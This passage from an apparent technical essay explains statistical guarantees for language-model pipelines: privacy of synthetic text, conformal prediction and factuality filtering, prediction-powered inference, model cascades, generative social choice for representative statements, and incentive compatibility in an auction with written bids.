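Generating each token takes a lot of computation because it requires one prediction per record in the batch. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reduces this by clipping only the difference between the scores with and without the private record. Most of a score reflects general knowledge of the language, so a clipping range about one-eighth as wide is enough. Smaller batches then give the same privacy at the same temperature, which reduces computation by a factor of eight or more.

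### What these guarantees still assume

Both proofs cover individual records, and a person may have more than one. If a patient has five notes in the data, a stated ε of 1 could be as high as 5 for that patient, and in that case the 73 percent in the earlier example would rise to 99.3 percent. The hospital can limit each patient to one note or count all of a patient's notes as a single record. Even then, Ponomareva and colleagues point out, one person's secret can appear in other people's records, as when several relatives discuss the same illness. They also note that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss what counts as a record.

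The private text must also be absent from the model's training data, so "any model" here means any model built without that text. Differential privacy compares runs with and without a record, and the proofs treat the model as the same in both. A model trained on the hospital's notes might reproduce one in reply to the first prompt, before the algorithm takes any vote or adds any noise.

Every other use of the private data must also count toward the total. Xie and colleagues treat labels such as a review's star rating as public and put them in the prompts. If the hospital did the same with diagnoses, the guarantee would not cover them. Chien and colleagues protect the labels, but they chose the number of rounds partly by running their method without noise on the private data. This is common in research, but in a real release it would use the data without privacy protection. Vinod and colleagues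 warn that tuning can add to the privacy loss.

Finally, the guarantee covers the model's output, not who sees the input. Lin and colleagues assume that the company running the model is untrustworthy, and Private Evolution protects against it by building every prompt from public text and noisy results. The hospital can run the embedding model on its own computers. In private prediction, whoever runs the model sees every record. MAPLE's later prompts contain no private text, but in the experiments one of Google's Gemini models read the private abstracts to fill in the table. A hospital that doesn't want to share its notes with Google would have to use a local model for that step. According to *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026), most existing methods also assume that the texts are already collected in one place, so people whose texts are still on their own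 phones would first have to give them to someone they trust.

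## Proofs that rest on a random sample of checked answers

The clinician can judge an abstract by reading it, but reading all 10,000 would defeat the purpose of using a model. Reading a few hundred drawn at random is practical, and this calibration sample can support proofs that hold whatever pattern the model's errors follow. Researchers use these samples to set a cutoff for a model's doubtful statements, to correct a biased count, and to decide which documents a cheap model can handle alone.

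### Conformal prediction

Suppose the clinician wants to classify each abstract as one of 20 study designs, and the model gives each design a probability. Even if these probabilities are badly wrong, conformal prediction can use them to give each abstract a list of designs that includes the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

The clinician first labels 99 randomly chosen abstracts. Each one gets a score equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct design, so higher scores mean larger errors. The wrapper sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. If that score is 0.85, the wrapper lists, for every new abstract, each design to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15 percent.

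The proof only involves counting ranks. The correct design for a new abstract also has a score, though it is still unknown, so with the 99 calibration scores there are 100 in total. If the abstracts are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the list includes the correct design.

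With n calibration scores and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the list then includes the right answer with probability at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The rank can't exceed n, so a 90 percent target needs at least 9 calibration cases and a 99 percent target at least 99.

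The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method makes no assumptions about the model. If the model's probabilities were random numbers, the lists would still include the correct design 90 percent of the time, but they would name about 18 of the 20 designs.

The 90 percent is an average over abstracts. If nine in ten abstracts are about drugs and the rest are about surgery, lists that are always right for drugs and always wrong for surgery meet the target. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can promise 90 percent for every individual case without further assumptions. The clinician can get the guarantee for each group by calibrating on separate samples of drug and surgery abstracts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) instead lets the threshold vary with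 features of the prompt, because a single threshold can fail too often on hard prompts and be needlessly cautious on easy ones.

The 90 percent is also an average over the calibration samples the clinician might have drawn. With 99 cases, the long-run success rate of the resulting threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a clinician with an unlucky sample could get 85 percent. With 1,000 cases, the rate usually falls between 88 and 92 percent.

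### Removing doubtful claims from a text

A biography or an explanation can't be picked from a short list of possible answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, handle such texts by deleting claims. One call to GPT-4 writes an answer, and another splits it into separate claims. The wrapper scores each claim, deletes those below a threshold, and has GPT-4 merge the rest into a paragraph. To compute the most effective score they tried, they generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.

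The threshold comes from the same ranking argument, applied to whole answers. Suppose a calibration answer has five claims, with scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a person finds that only the claim with a score of 2 is false. The answer then needs a threshold of 3 to remove everything false. The wrapper computes this threshold for each of 99 calibration answers and uses the 90th smallest. With probability at least 90 percent, a new answer needs a threshold no higher than the one used, and then every claim that remains is true.

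Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, only about a quarter of GPT-4's answers were free of errors. Deleting about half of the claims raised that to about 80 percent. One answer about the name John Estes described four people, and the filtered version kept only the blues musician. For math problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. The average results matched the targets closely, but each threshold came from only 25 answers, and the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits.

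The reference answer here can be any body of knowledge, paired with a yes-or-no judge of whether it supports a claim. In the experiments, the two researchers judged the claims themselves using Google, accepting subjective statements and rejecting claims they couldn't verify. An answer with no claims left also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't show that an answer is useful. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often leave little or nothing of an answer, and that the guarantee fails when the calibration questions differ from the real ones.

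Mohri and Hashimoto's shortcut of checking each claim only once assumes that the model neither adds nor drops claims when the final call merges them. A wrapper can avoid this assumption by printing the surviving claims as a list. Deleting claims can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method to require that the remaining steps be coherent as well as true.

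### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes the clinician needs only a number, such as the share of abstracts that describe randomized trials. Suppose the model marks 30 percent of 10,000 abstracts as trials. The clinician reads another 500, drawn at random from the same source, and compares the model's labels with their own. The model wrongly marks 8 percent of the 500 as trials and wrongly leaves 3 percent unmarked, so it overstates the share by 5 points. Subtracting 5 from 30 gives an estimate of 25 percent.

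Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here f is the model's label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and y is the clinician's. The first term covers the N = 10,000 abstracts that only the model labeled, and the second covers the n = 500 that both labeled. Averaged over all possible samples, the second term equals the model's true overstatement, so the estimate is unbiased for any model.

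A 95 percent confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(σ²₍f−y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N),

where σ² stands for a variance. The difference f − y is 1 for 8 percent of abstracts, −1 for 3 percent and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The variance of f is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.1075/500 + 0.21/10,000), or about 3.0 percentage points. With the 500 human labels alone, the variance would be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and the margin about 3.8 points. Without the model, the clinician would have to read almost 800 abstracts to get the margin down to 3.0. These intervals rely on the bell-curve approximation for averages, which is good at this sample size. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that don't need it.

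If the clinician cares only about the 10,000 abstracts in the pile and draws the 500 from among them, the model's 30 percent has no sampling error. Only the correction is uncertain, and the margin falls to about 2.8 points. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use this setup because people who evaluate AI systems usually have a fixed set of test cases. They call the human labels ground truth because the labels define what the study measures, even though they contain noise. A clinician with a looser definition of a randomized trial would get an equally valid number other than 25 percent.

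*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is algebraically the same as an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. That estimator combines a small, careful survey with rough information about the whole population.

If the model is bad enough, using its labels gives a worse estimate than ignoring them. If the 500 abstracts had shown 15 percent false positives and 10 percent false negatives, the estimate would still be 25 percent, but the margin would be about 4.5 points. Multiplying each of the model's labels by a weight λ solves this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes its variance no larger than with human labels alone. With the best λ, the margin is about 3.5 points for the bad model and 2.7 for the original one. In practice, the wrapper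 has to estimate λ from the same sample, so these properties hold only approximately.

Epidemiologists have long used another method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for errors in medical tests. Here it estimates how often the model recognizes a real trial and how often it recognizes a non-trial, then uses those two rates to correct the model's figure of 30 percent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. In the clinician's example, their formula gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate a margin of error of about 3.7 points, hardly better than using the human labels alone.

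### Design-based supervised learning

Errors do more damage when a researcher uses the labels to explain something. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of old and new abstracts, and 25 percent of each group describe trials. The model misses some trials reported in an older style, so its labels show 15 percent for old abstracts and 25 percent for new ones. Trials then seem to have become much more common, even though 95 percent of the labels are correct.

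In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90 percent accurate. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Adding more documents would not fix this, because it would narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

Their method, design-based supervised learning, requires the researcher to know each document's probability π of being drawn for expert labeling. The wrapper replaces each label with

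g + (R/π)(y − g),

where g is the prediction, y is the expert's label, and R is 1 if the expert read the document and 0 if not. If the expert reads 500 of 10,000 abstracts at random, π is 0.05, and each error the expert finds counts 20 times. An abstract that the model wrongly marked "yes" gets the value 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. That makes no sense as a label for one abstract, but the average is right. With probability π the value is g + (y − g)/π, and otherwise it is g, so its expected value is g + (y − g) = y. A regression on these values is therefore accurate in large samples, even if the model's errors depend on the age of the abstract.

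The selection probabilities don't have to be equal. The expert could read half of the doubtful abstracts and 2 percent of the easy ones, as long as every abstract has some chance of being selected. The method doesn't cover abstracts that arrive after the draw, because those could not have been selected.

A clinician who keeps reading until the interval looks narrow enough can't use the usual formula, because the chance of stopping at a misleading moment adds to the error. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, construct intervals that stay valid whenever the user stops, and they send people the cases where human labels are hardest to predict. They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Reaching a total width of 10 percentage points took about 870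 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best earlier method. A conventional 95 percent interval of that width needs a fixed sample of about 385, so being able to stop at any time took more than twice as many labels.

### Two thresholds in a cascade

When the clinician needs the list of trials and not just their number, a cascade can reduce how many abstracts a large model has to process. A small model scores every abstract by how likely it is to match. The wrapper accepts abstracts that score above a high threshold, rejects those below a low threshold, and sends the rest to the large model.

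The cascade's precision is the share of accepted abstracts that really match, and its recall is the share of real matches that it accepts. If the large model's labels count as correct, all errors come from abstracts that the cascade does not send to that model. Raising the high threshold improves precision and lowering the low threshold improves recall, but both changes send more abstracts to the large model.

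Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 abstracts score above the high threshold, 6,500 score below the low one, and 2,000 lie in between. The large model would have accepted 1,400 of the high-scoring group and 150 of the low-scoring group, and it accepts 950 of those in between. The cascade accepts all 1,500 high-scoring abstracts plus those 950, for a total of 2,450. The large model would have accepted 2,350 of these, so precision is about 96 percent. It would have accepted 2,500 of the full 10,000, so recall is 94 percent. Apart from the calibration sample, the large model processes a fifth of the abstracts.

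*Semantic Operators* (2024) describes LOTUS, an open-source system that applies this method to tables of text. Users write instructions in plain language for operations such as filtering, matching and ranking. Each operation has a "gold algorithm", a thorough but slow procedure that defines the reference answer. For a filter, the gold algorithm runs the large model on every row separately. The user sets targets for precision and recall relative to the reference answer, and the maximum allowed probability δ of missing them.

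To choose the thresholds, LOTUS labels a sample of rows with the large model. If only 100 of 10,000 abstracts match, a plain random sample of 300 would contain about three matches, too few to estimate recall well. LOTUS therefore samples high-scoring rows more often and corrects for this with weights, much as Egami and colleagues do. It also mixes in some plain random sampling in case the small model's scores are misleading. It allows each threshold a failure probability of δ/2, so the chance that either fails is at most δ. In the paper's experiments δ is 0.2 by default, so up to one run in five may miss a target.

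The savings are largest for matching. Comparing 1,000 papers with 1,000 datasets to see which paper uses which dataset takes a million model calls under the gold algorithm. To reduce the number of calls, LOTUS can score pairs by the similarity of their embeddings, or have the model guess each paper's dataset and then look for similar names. It works out which option would need less computation and uses that one. Across its operations, LOTUS ran up to 1,000 times faster than the gold algorithms.

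LOTUS must score the whole table before choosing thresholds. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) describes a version for the database company Snowflake that works in batches and refines the thresholds as labels accumulate. Several machines can each process part of the table without communicating, but their failure probabilities add up. If ten machines each have a 1 percent chance of missing the precision target, the guarantee for the whole table holds with probability at least 90 percent.

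LOTUS's bounds also use the bell-curve approximation, which can be inaccurate when a sample contains few matches. According to Liskowski and Schmaus, a later system called BARGAIN instead uses bounds that hold at any sample size.

### Why testing many thresholds needs a correction

A wrapper that searches for the cheapest safe threshold may test dozens on one sample. Suppose it tests 50 slightly unsafe thresholds, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing. If the tests were independent, at least one threshold would pass by chance with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, and the wrapper would then choose an unsafe threshold. Tests on the same sample are not independent, so the true probability is lower, but it can still be far above 5 percent.

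The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of thresholds, so each of the 50 must pass a test with a 0.1 percent failure rate. This is safe but often too strict. Fixed sequence testing avoids the division. The wrapper tests the thresholds in an order set in advance, usually from most to least cautious, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ regardless of the number of thresholds.

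### A judge that defers when unsure

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed sequence testing to models that judge which of two texts is better. The judge answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample, the judge's answers agree with the majority of human annotators at the target rate or better. This guarantee covers the particular threshold in use, whereas the basic conformal guarantee covers only the average over possible samples.

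Suppose the target is 90 percent, δ is 10 percent, and a threshold leaves 100 calibration cases on which the judge is confident enough to answer. If the judge's true disagreement rate at that threshold were 10 percent, the chance of five or fewer disagreements would be about 5.8 percent, and the chance of six or fewer about 11.7 percent. The threshold therefore passes with five disagreements and fails with six. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 cases to pass, so the sequence of thresholds has to start at one that leaves at least 22.

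The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the judge defer too often. Jung and colleagues found that models overestimate how often people agree with them. They instead prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of one human annotator's choices, and average the results, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement.

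They then built a cascade in which a small model, Mistral-7B, judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the cases Mistral is unsure about, and GPT-4 takes the cases GPT-3.5 is also unsure about. If GPT-4 is unsure too, the cascade gives no answer. They tested it on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement, δ at 10 percent, and 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data.

| Method | Share of pairs judged (%) | Runs that met the target (%) |
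|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with a threshold chosen without correction | 57.7 | 47.5 |
| Cascade with fixed sequence testing | 55.7 | 90.8 |

Choosing the threshold without a correction failed in more than half of the runs, and GPT-4 judged barely more pairs that way than the cascade did. The two cheaper models made more than half of the cascade's judgments. The cascade left about 44 percent of the pairs unjudged, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

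### Agreement with a stronger model

Jung and colleagues calibrate against human judgments, while LOTUS and Snowflake's cascades calibrate against a larger model. Liskowski and Schmaus call it reasonable to treat the larger model's labels as the truth when that model is much more accurate than the small one. But the guarantee, like the one for Kim and colleagues' cascade, covers only agreement with the larger model. If the larger model misses trials described in an older style, a cascade with perfect recall relative to it may miss them too, and the calibration sample will not reveal the problem.

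The proofs work the same way whoever supplies the labels, so the clinician could label LOTUS's calibration sample by hand, and the targets would be measured against their own judgment. The guarantee would then have to cover the large model's mistakes on the doubtful abstracts too, and there might be no thresholds that meet the targets. An easier option is to let the large model set the thresholds and have the clinician check a random sample of the final labels. That gives a valid estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't correct the list.

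## Proofs of fair representation from accurate queries

A summary of public opinion is harder to check than the label on an abstract. Suppose a city asks its residents what to do about traffic on its main street and wants to publish five short statements that fairly reflect thousands of free-text replies. A model could write five plausible statements from a single prompt, but nobody could tell just by reading them whether they leave out the views of a sizable group.

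Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, defines fair representation precisely, but its definitions usually apply to a fixed list of candidates. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants supply the candidates by writing short statements, and they rate each other's, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains. A statement that nobody submitted can't win, even if it would suit many people better. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead treats every possible statement as a candidate.

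The wrapper can't list all these candidates, so it uses model calls to find them. Fish and colleagues first assume that the model answers two kinds of query perfectly, and prove that the resulting statements are representative. They then measure how close a real model comes to this. Unlike the guarantees in the last three sections, this one depends on how accurate the model is.

### The two queries

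Let uᵢ(α) be participant i's rating of how well statement α captures their view, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The wrapper has each participant's free-text answers but not these ratings.

A *discriminative query*, DISC(i, α), returns uᵢ(α). In practice, a model reads participant i's answers and predicts the rating.

A *generative query*, GEN(S, r), takes a group of participants S and a number r. It returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within S is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement may appeal to only one person. If r is the size of the group, the query maximizes the lowest rating, which favors common ground. A generative query is much harder than the first type of query, because the model has to find both the right people and the best statement for them.

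### Balanced justified representation

If n participants share k statements, each statement should stand for n/k people. A slate (the chosen set of statements) satisfies *balanced justified representation* if there is a way to assign n/k people to each statement, rounding up or down, that leaves no large, like-minded group ignored. Write ω(i) for the statement assigned to participant i. Then there must be no group S, statement α and rating θ for which

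|S| ≥ n/k, and every i in S has uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ.

Such a group is big enough to deserve a statement, and every member would rate α at θ or higher but rates their assigned statement below θ. The statement α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written.

Suppose ten residents reply. Eight want to close the street to cars and two want to keep it open, and each approves every statement on their own side and no others. In a slate of five statements, each represents two people. The slate must contain exactly four statements for closing the street and one against. If it had only three for closing, at least two supporters would be represented by a statement they reject, and two people are enough to deserve a statement they approve. If all five were for closing, the two opponents would be represented by a statement they reject.

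The older axiom of justified representation doesn't require equal-sized groups. A slate with one statement for closing the street and four against would satisfy it, because each of the ten residents approves at least one statement. But anyone reading that slate would think most residents oppose the closure, when most support it.

Other axioms prevent this by adding up each person's ratings of the whole slate, which can favor vague statements. Suppose a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate each of two vague statements 2. The vague pair gives each person a total of 4 and the specific pair gives 3, so these axioms reject the specific pair. Balanced justified representation counts only each person's rating of their assigned statement, so it requires the specific pair. Fish and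 colleagues prefer this result because a list of vague, inoffensive statements does little to show what people think.

A stronger rule, under which no group of n/k people would all prefer some other statement to their own, can't always be satisfied. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people whose cyclic preferences make every slate of three break this rule. This problem goes away if a group's objection counts only when switching statements would raise every member's rating from below a common threshold θ to at least θ.

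### The greedy process

The wrapper builds the slate in k rounds. In each round, it calls GEN on everyone who doesn't yet have a statement, with r = n/k, and adds the result to the slate. It then uses DISC to get each of these people's ratings of the new statement and assigns the statement to the n/k people with the highest ratings.

In the example with ten residents, the first query searches for a statement that two people rate as highly as possible. Suppose it returns a statement for closing the street. The wrapper assigns it to two of the eight residents who approve it. After three more rounds like this, only the two opponents remain, so the last query returns a statement for keeping the street open. The order could differ, but the slate always has four statements for closing the street and one for keeping it open. The process takes five generative queries and 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 discriminative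 ones.

This works in general for any group of at least n/k people who would all rate some statement α at θ or higher. Everyone eventually gets a statement, so there is a first round in which a member of the group gets one. At the start of that round, the whole group is still waiting, so at least n/k of the remaining people would rate α at θ or higher. The generative query returns the best statement by this measure, so at least n/k people also rate its statement at θ or higher. The wrapper assigns it to the people who rate it highest, including a member of the group. That member rates their statement at θ or higher, so the group is not ignored.

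The same argument applies to any part of the group with at least n/k members, so fewer than n/k members end up with a statement they rate below θ. In the example, that is at most one person.

The guarantee does not cover smaller minorities. If only one resident opposed closing the street, the first four rounds would serve eight of the nine supporters, and the last statement would have to suit both the ninth supporter and the opponent as well as possible.

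### When a prompt can't hold everyone

Each generative query needs the opinions of everyone still waiting. At a few hundred tokens per person, the opinions from a large consultation won't fit in one prompt, so Fish and colleagues studied queries that cover a limited number of people.

If each query is limited to slightly fewer than n/k people, no process can guarantee balanced justified representation, however many queries it makes. Suppose 100 people need five statements and each query covers at most 16 people. All 100 would approve one popular statement, but every group of 16 also has a narrow statement that only its members would approve. When the process queries 16 people, all of them would approve both statements, so an accurate oracle may return the narrow one every time. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people, leaving at least 20, who are enough to deserve a statement and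 would all approve the popular one.

Queries that cover 20 people are enough in principle, because the wrapper can try every group of 20 and compare the results. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. Larger queries don't solve this unless each covers a substantial share of the participants. Fish and colleagues prove that, with n people and k statements, a process limited to n/8 people per query needs at least (2/k)e^(n/12k) generative queries. For 10,000 people and ten statements, the minimum is about 3 × 10³⁵ queries, with up to 1,250 people in each.

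The proof divides the 10,000 people at random into five camps, each with its own popular statement. Every group of 500 people also has a narrow statement that only they support. A prompt with 1,250 people contains about 250 from each camp, so some narrow statement almost always has more support within the prompt than any popular one. Ten narrow statements satisfy at most 5,000 people, so at least 5,000 are left out, including at least 1,000 from one camp, which is enough to deserve a statement.

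Real opinions are probably more orderly than this. A standard measure of their complexity is the VC dimension, d. Here it is the size of the largest possible group of people in which, for every subset, some statement gets a rating above some threshold from exactly that subset. If people's views lie on a line from left to right and they prefer statements close to their own position, d is 2. It can't be 3 because no statement appeals to the two people at the ends but not the one in the middle. With three dimensions of opinion, d is 4. Even with no known structure, d is at most about 1,000 if statements are limited to 50 English words.

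If d is finite, random samples are enough. In each round, the wrapper draws a sample of participants, drops those who already have a statement, and calls GEN on the rest. It still uses DISC on everyone who is waiting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation if the sample size is a large enough constant times

k⁴(d + log(k/δ)).

The number of participants doesn't appear in this formula, so the same prompt size works for a town or a country. But the required sample grows quickly with k. For five statements, d = 4 and a failure probability of one in a million, it is about 12,000 people, even if the constant is only 1. Smaller samples may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) notes that these methods also assume access to text from every participant.

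### When the queries are inexact

The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces perfect queries with approximate ones. It also lets statements differ in length and sets a word limit B for the whole slate. Each of the n participants controls B/n words, so a statement of c words needs the support of cn/B people. If the limit is 100 words and nine residents disagree with one, the lone opponent gets a ten-word statement and the nine get 90 words.

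In this version, the generative query takes a group, a rating level and a maximum length. It searches for the statement within that length that the most people in the group would rate at that level or higher. Four parameters describe the possible errors.

| Parameter | What can go wrong | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| β | A predicted rating is off by up to β points | Assigned statements can be 2β points worse |
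| δ | Supporters rate the generated statement up to δ points below the requested level | Assigned statements can be δ points worse |
| γ | The statement has only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have | A group must be 1/γ times as large |
| μ | The statement competes only with those up to a fraction μ of the allowed length | A group must be 1/μ times as large |

The last parameter reflects the tendency of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model they used, to write less than the word limit allows.

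The wrapper starts at the highest rating level and requests statements of every allowed length. If enough people have predicted ratings at or above the current level to justify a statement's length, it adds the statement and removes those people. When no statement qualifies, it moves down one level. It also keeps requesting statements aimed at the higher levels, because prediction errors may have caused it to miss a good statement's supporters earlier.

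The result satisfies a weaker form of the axiom. If a group S has at least 1/(γμ) times the number of people normally required for a statement α, and every member rates α at θ or higher, then at least one member rates their assigned statement at θ − (2β + δ) or higher.

Prediction errors count twice because they can affect both when the wrapper accepts a statement and whom it assigns to one. Suppose a group would rate some statement at θ. The generative query may return one that they rate only θ − δ, and the predictions may understate those ratings by β, so the wrapper may accept the statement only at level θ − δ − β. At that level, it may assign a statement to someone whose predicted rating is β too high, so their true rating is θ − δ − 2β.

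These losses can be large. If β and δ are both 1, and every member of a group would rate some statement at 5, the guarantee ensures only that at least one member has a statement they rate at 2 or higher. If both are 2, the allowed loss is 6 points, the full width of the scale, so nothing is guaranteed. The required group size is less sensitive to inaccuracy. With 1,000 residents and a 200-word limit, a 20-word statement normally needs 100 supporters. If γ and μ are both 0.8, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 157.

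Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on the loss of 2β + δ. Part of the reason is that a statement with a true rating of 1 and another with a true rating of 1 + 2β can both have a predicted rating of 1 + β, so the wrapper can't distinguish them. For group sizes, a small gap remains between what their process guarantees and what they prove impossible. With γ and μ at 0.8, their process guarantees a factor of about 1.56, and no process can guarantee 1.25 for a slate of five statements or 1.47 for a slate of 20. If all statements have the same cost and the wrapper is given γ and μ, a modified process closes the gap.

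They also ran simulations with 60 artificial people whose true ratings were known. The slates did much better than the worst-case guarantee, but small errors were often enough to break the exact axiom. When β and δ were 1 on a scale 20 points wide, and γ and μ were 0.85, 45 of 100 slates violated it, compared with none when the queries were exact.

### Whether anyone could verify the error bounds

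The city can run the process without knowing how large the errors are, which makes the process easier to use. But the city then doesn't know what guarantee it has.

The bound β must hold for every participant and every statement, but the available tests measure overall accuracy, which doesn't limit the largest error. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict 500 ratings that 100 people had given to sample statements about abortion policy, and the average error was 0.93 points. Their greedy process uses only the order of the ratings, and the model put 86.7 percent of pairs with different ratings in the right order.

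A random sample can't establish a maximum error either. Like the clinician's 300 error-free labels, 300 predictions within β of the true ratings would show only that less than 1 percent of all predictions miss by more than β. With 1,000 people and 50 statements, nearly 500 predictions could still miss by more than β, while the theorem requires that none do. The wrapper also assigns statements to the people with the highest predicted ratings, so it tends to pick cases where the model has overestimated. A random sample of predictions would understate the errors in those cases.

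The generative query is even harder to test, because γ measures its answer against the best statement anyone could write. Finding a better statement would show that the model had fallen short, but no finite search can show in general that none exists. In both papers, models had trouble picking out people who might agree on a statement, so the group was chosen by other methods and the model wrote a statement for it.

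*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls generative social choice the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. Anyone can check the proof, but its assumptions about the model are harder to verify. When Boehmer and colleagues evaluated their system, they couldn't ask the original participants for ratings, so they used a second GPT-4o prompt to supply the "true" ones. These ratings correlated relatively weakly with those from the prompt their system used, so at least one of the two prompts probably produces sizable errors.

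The same difficulty arises when simulated people stand in for a population. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study models that consult simulated individuals before answering a contentious question. They prove that if ratings have a certain mathematical structure, the number of individuals to simulate need only grow with the logarithm of the population. But how well the answers represent real people depends on how closely the simulations match them. The experiments couldn't measure this because they had no ratings from those people.

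The city can check part of the result without verifying any of these bounds. In the version with k equal statements, an ignored group must include at least n/k people who rate their assigned statements below θ. So if everyone rates their assigned statement and fewer than n/k ratings fall below θ, no group is ignored at that level or any lower one, however the model behaved. In a survey by Fish and colleagues, 16 of 100 people rated their assigned statements below 5 ("excellently"). With five statements, an ignored group would need at least 20 people, so a group among those 100 could have been ignored only at the top level, 6.

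Another option is to replace the generative query with one that any model can answer. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) looks for a single statement acceptable to a whole population, and its generative query is a random sample of what a model writes. A group of 30 percent of voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70 percent, plus a small margin ε, of the model's output. The wrapper collects many samples, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favorite of the statements left, until only one remains. With high probability, no group can block the remaining statement, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

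This proof assumes nothing about how well the model writes, and it doesn't need predicted ratings if real people do the striking out. But the guarantee is relative to the model's own output, so a group gets little protection if the model rarely writes statements the group likes. With ε at 10 percent and a 5 percent chance of failure, the proof also requires about 10,800 statements, and the first voter would have to read them all to find the worst one.

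## Proofs that honest reporting pays

The proofs about the city's statements assume that every resident replies sincerely. A resident who cares about the result might exaggerate, and is more tempted to when written replies decide who gets goods or money. *Incentive compatibility* means that no participant gains by reporting falsely. In the strongest form, honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do. In a weaker form, called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, honesty is best on average for each participant as long as everyone else is honest. Either form can hold approximately, meaning that a participant gains at most a small amount by lying.

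The classical proofs assume that the rule works from exact numbers. If a model estimates some of those numbers from text, a participant may gain from a lie that offsets the model's error.

### An auction with written bids

Suppose a charity auctions a tablet and a stylus, and bidders describe in writing what they want. A model reads each description separately and estimates what every bundle is worth to that bidder. The wrapper then applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which chooses the allocation with the highest total value and charges each bidder the amount by which their presence reduces the others' total value.

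Ana values the tablet alone at $200, the stylus alone at nothing and the pair at $300. Ben values the tablet at $150, the stylus at $80 and the pair at $230. With exact values, Ana gets both items. Without her, Ben would have received both, which he values at $230, so she pays $230 and gains $70.

Now suppose the model reads Ana's honest description and estimates $285 for the pair and $215 for the tablet. Splitting the items seems better, because $215 + $80 = $295, which is more than $285. Ana gets only the tablet, pays $230 − $80 = $150, and comes out $50 ahead. If she had exaggerated her need for the pair, she would have won both and come out $70 ahead, $20 more than she got by being honest.

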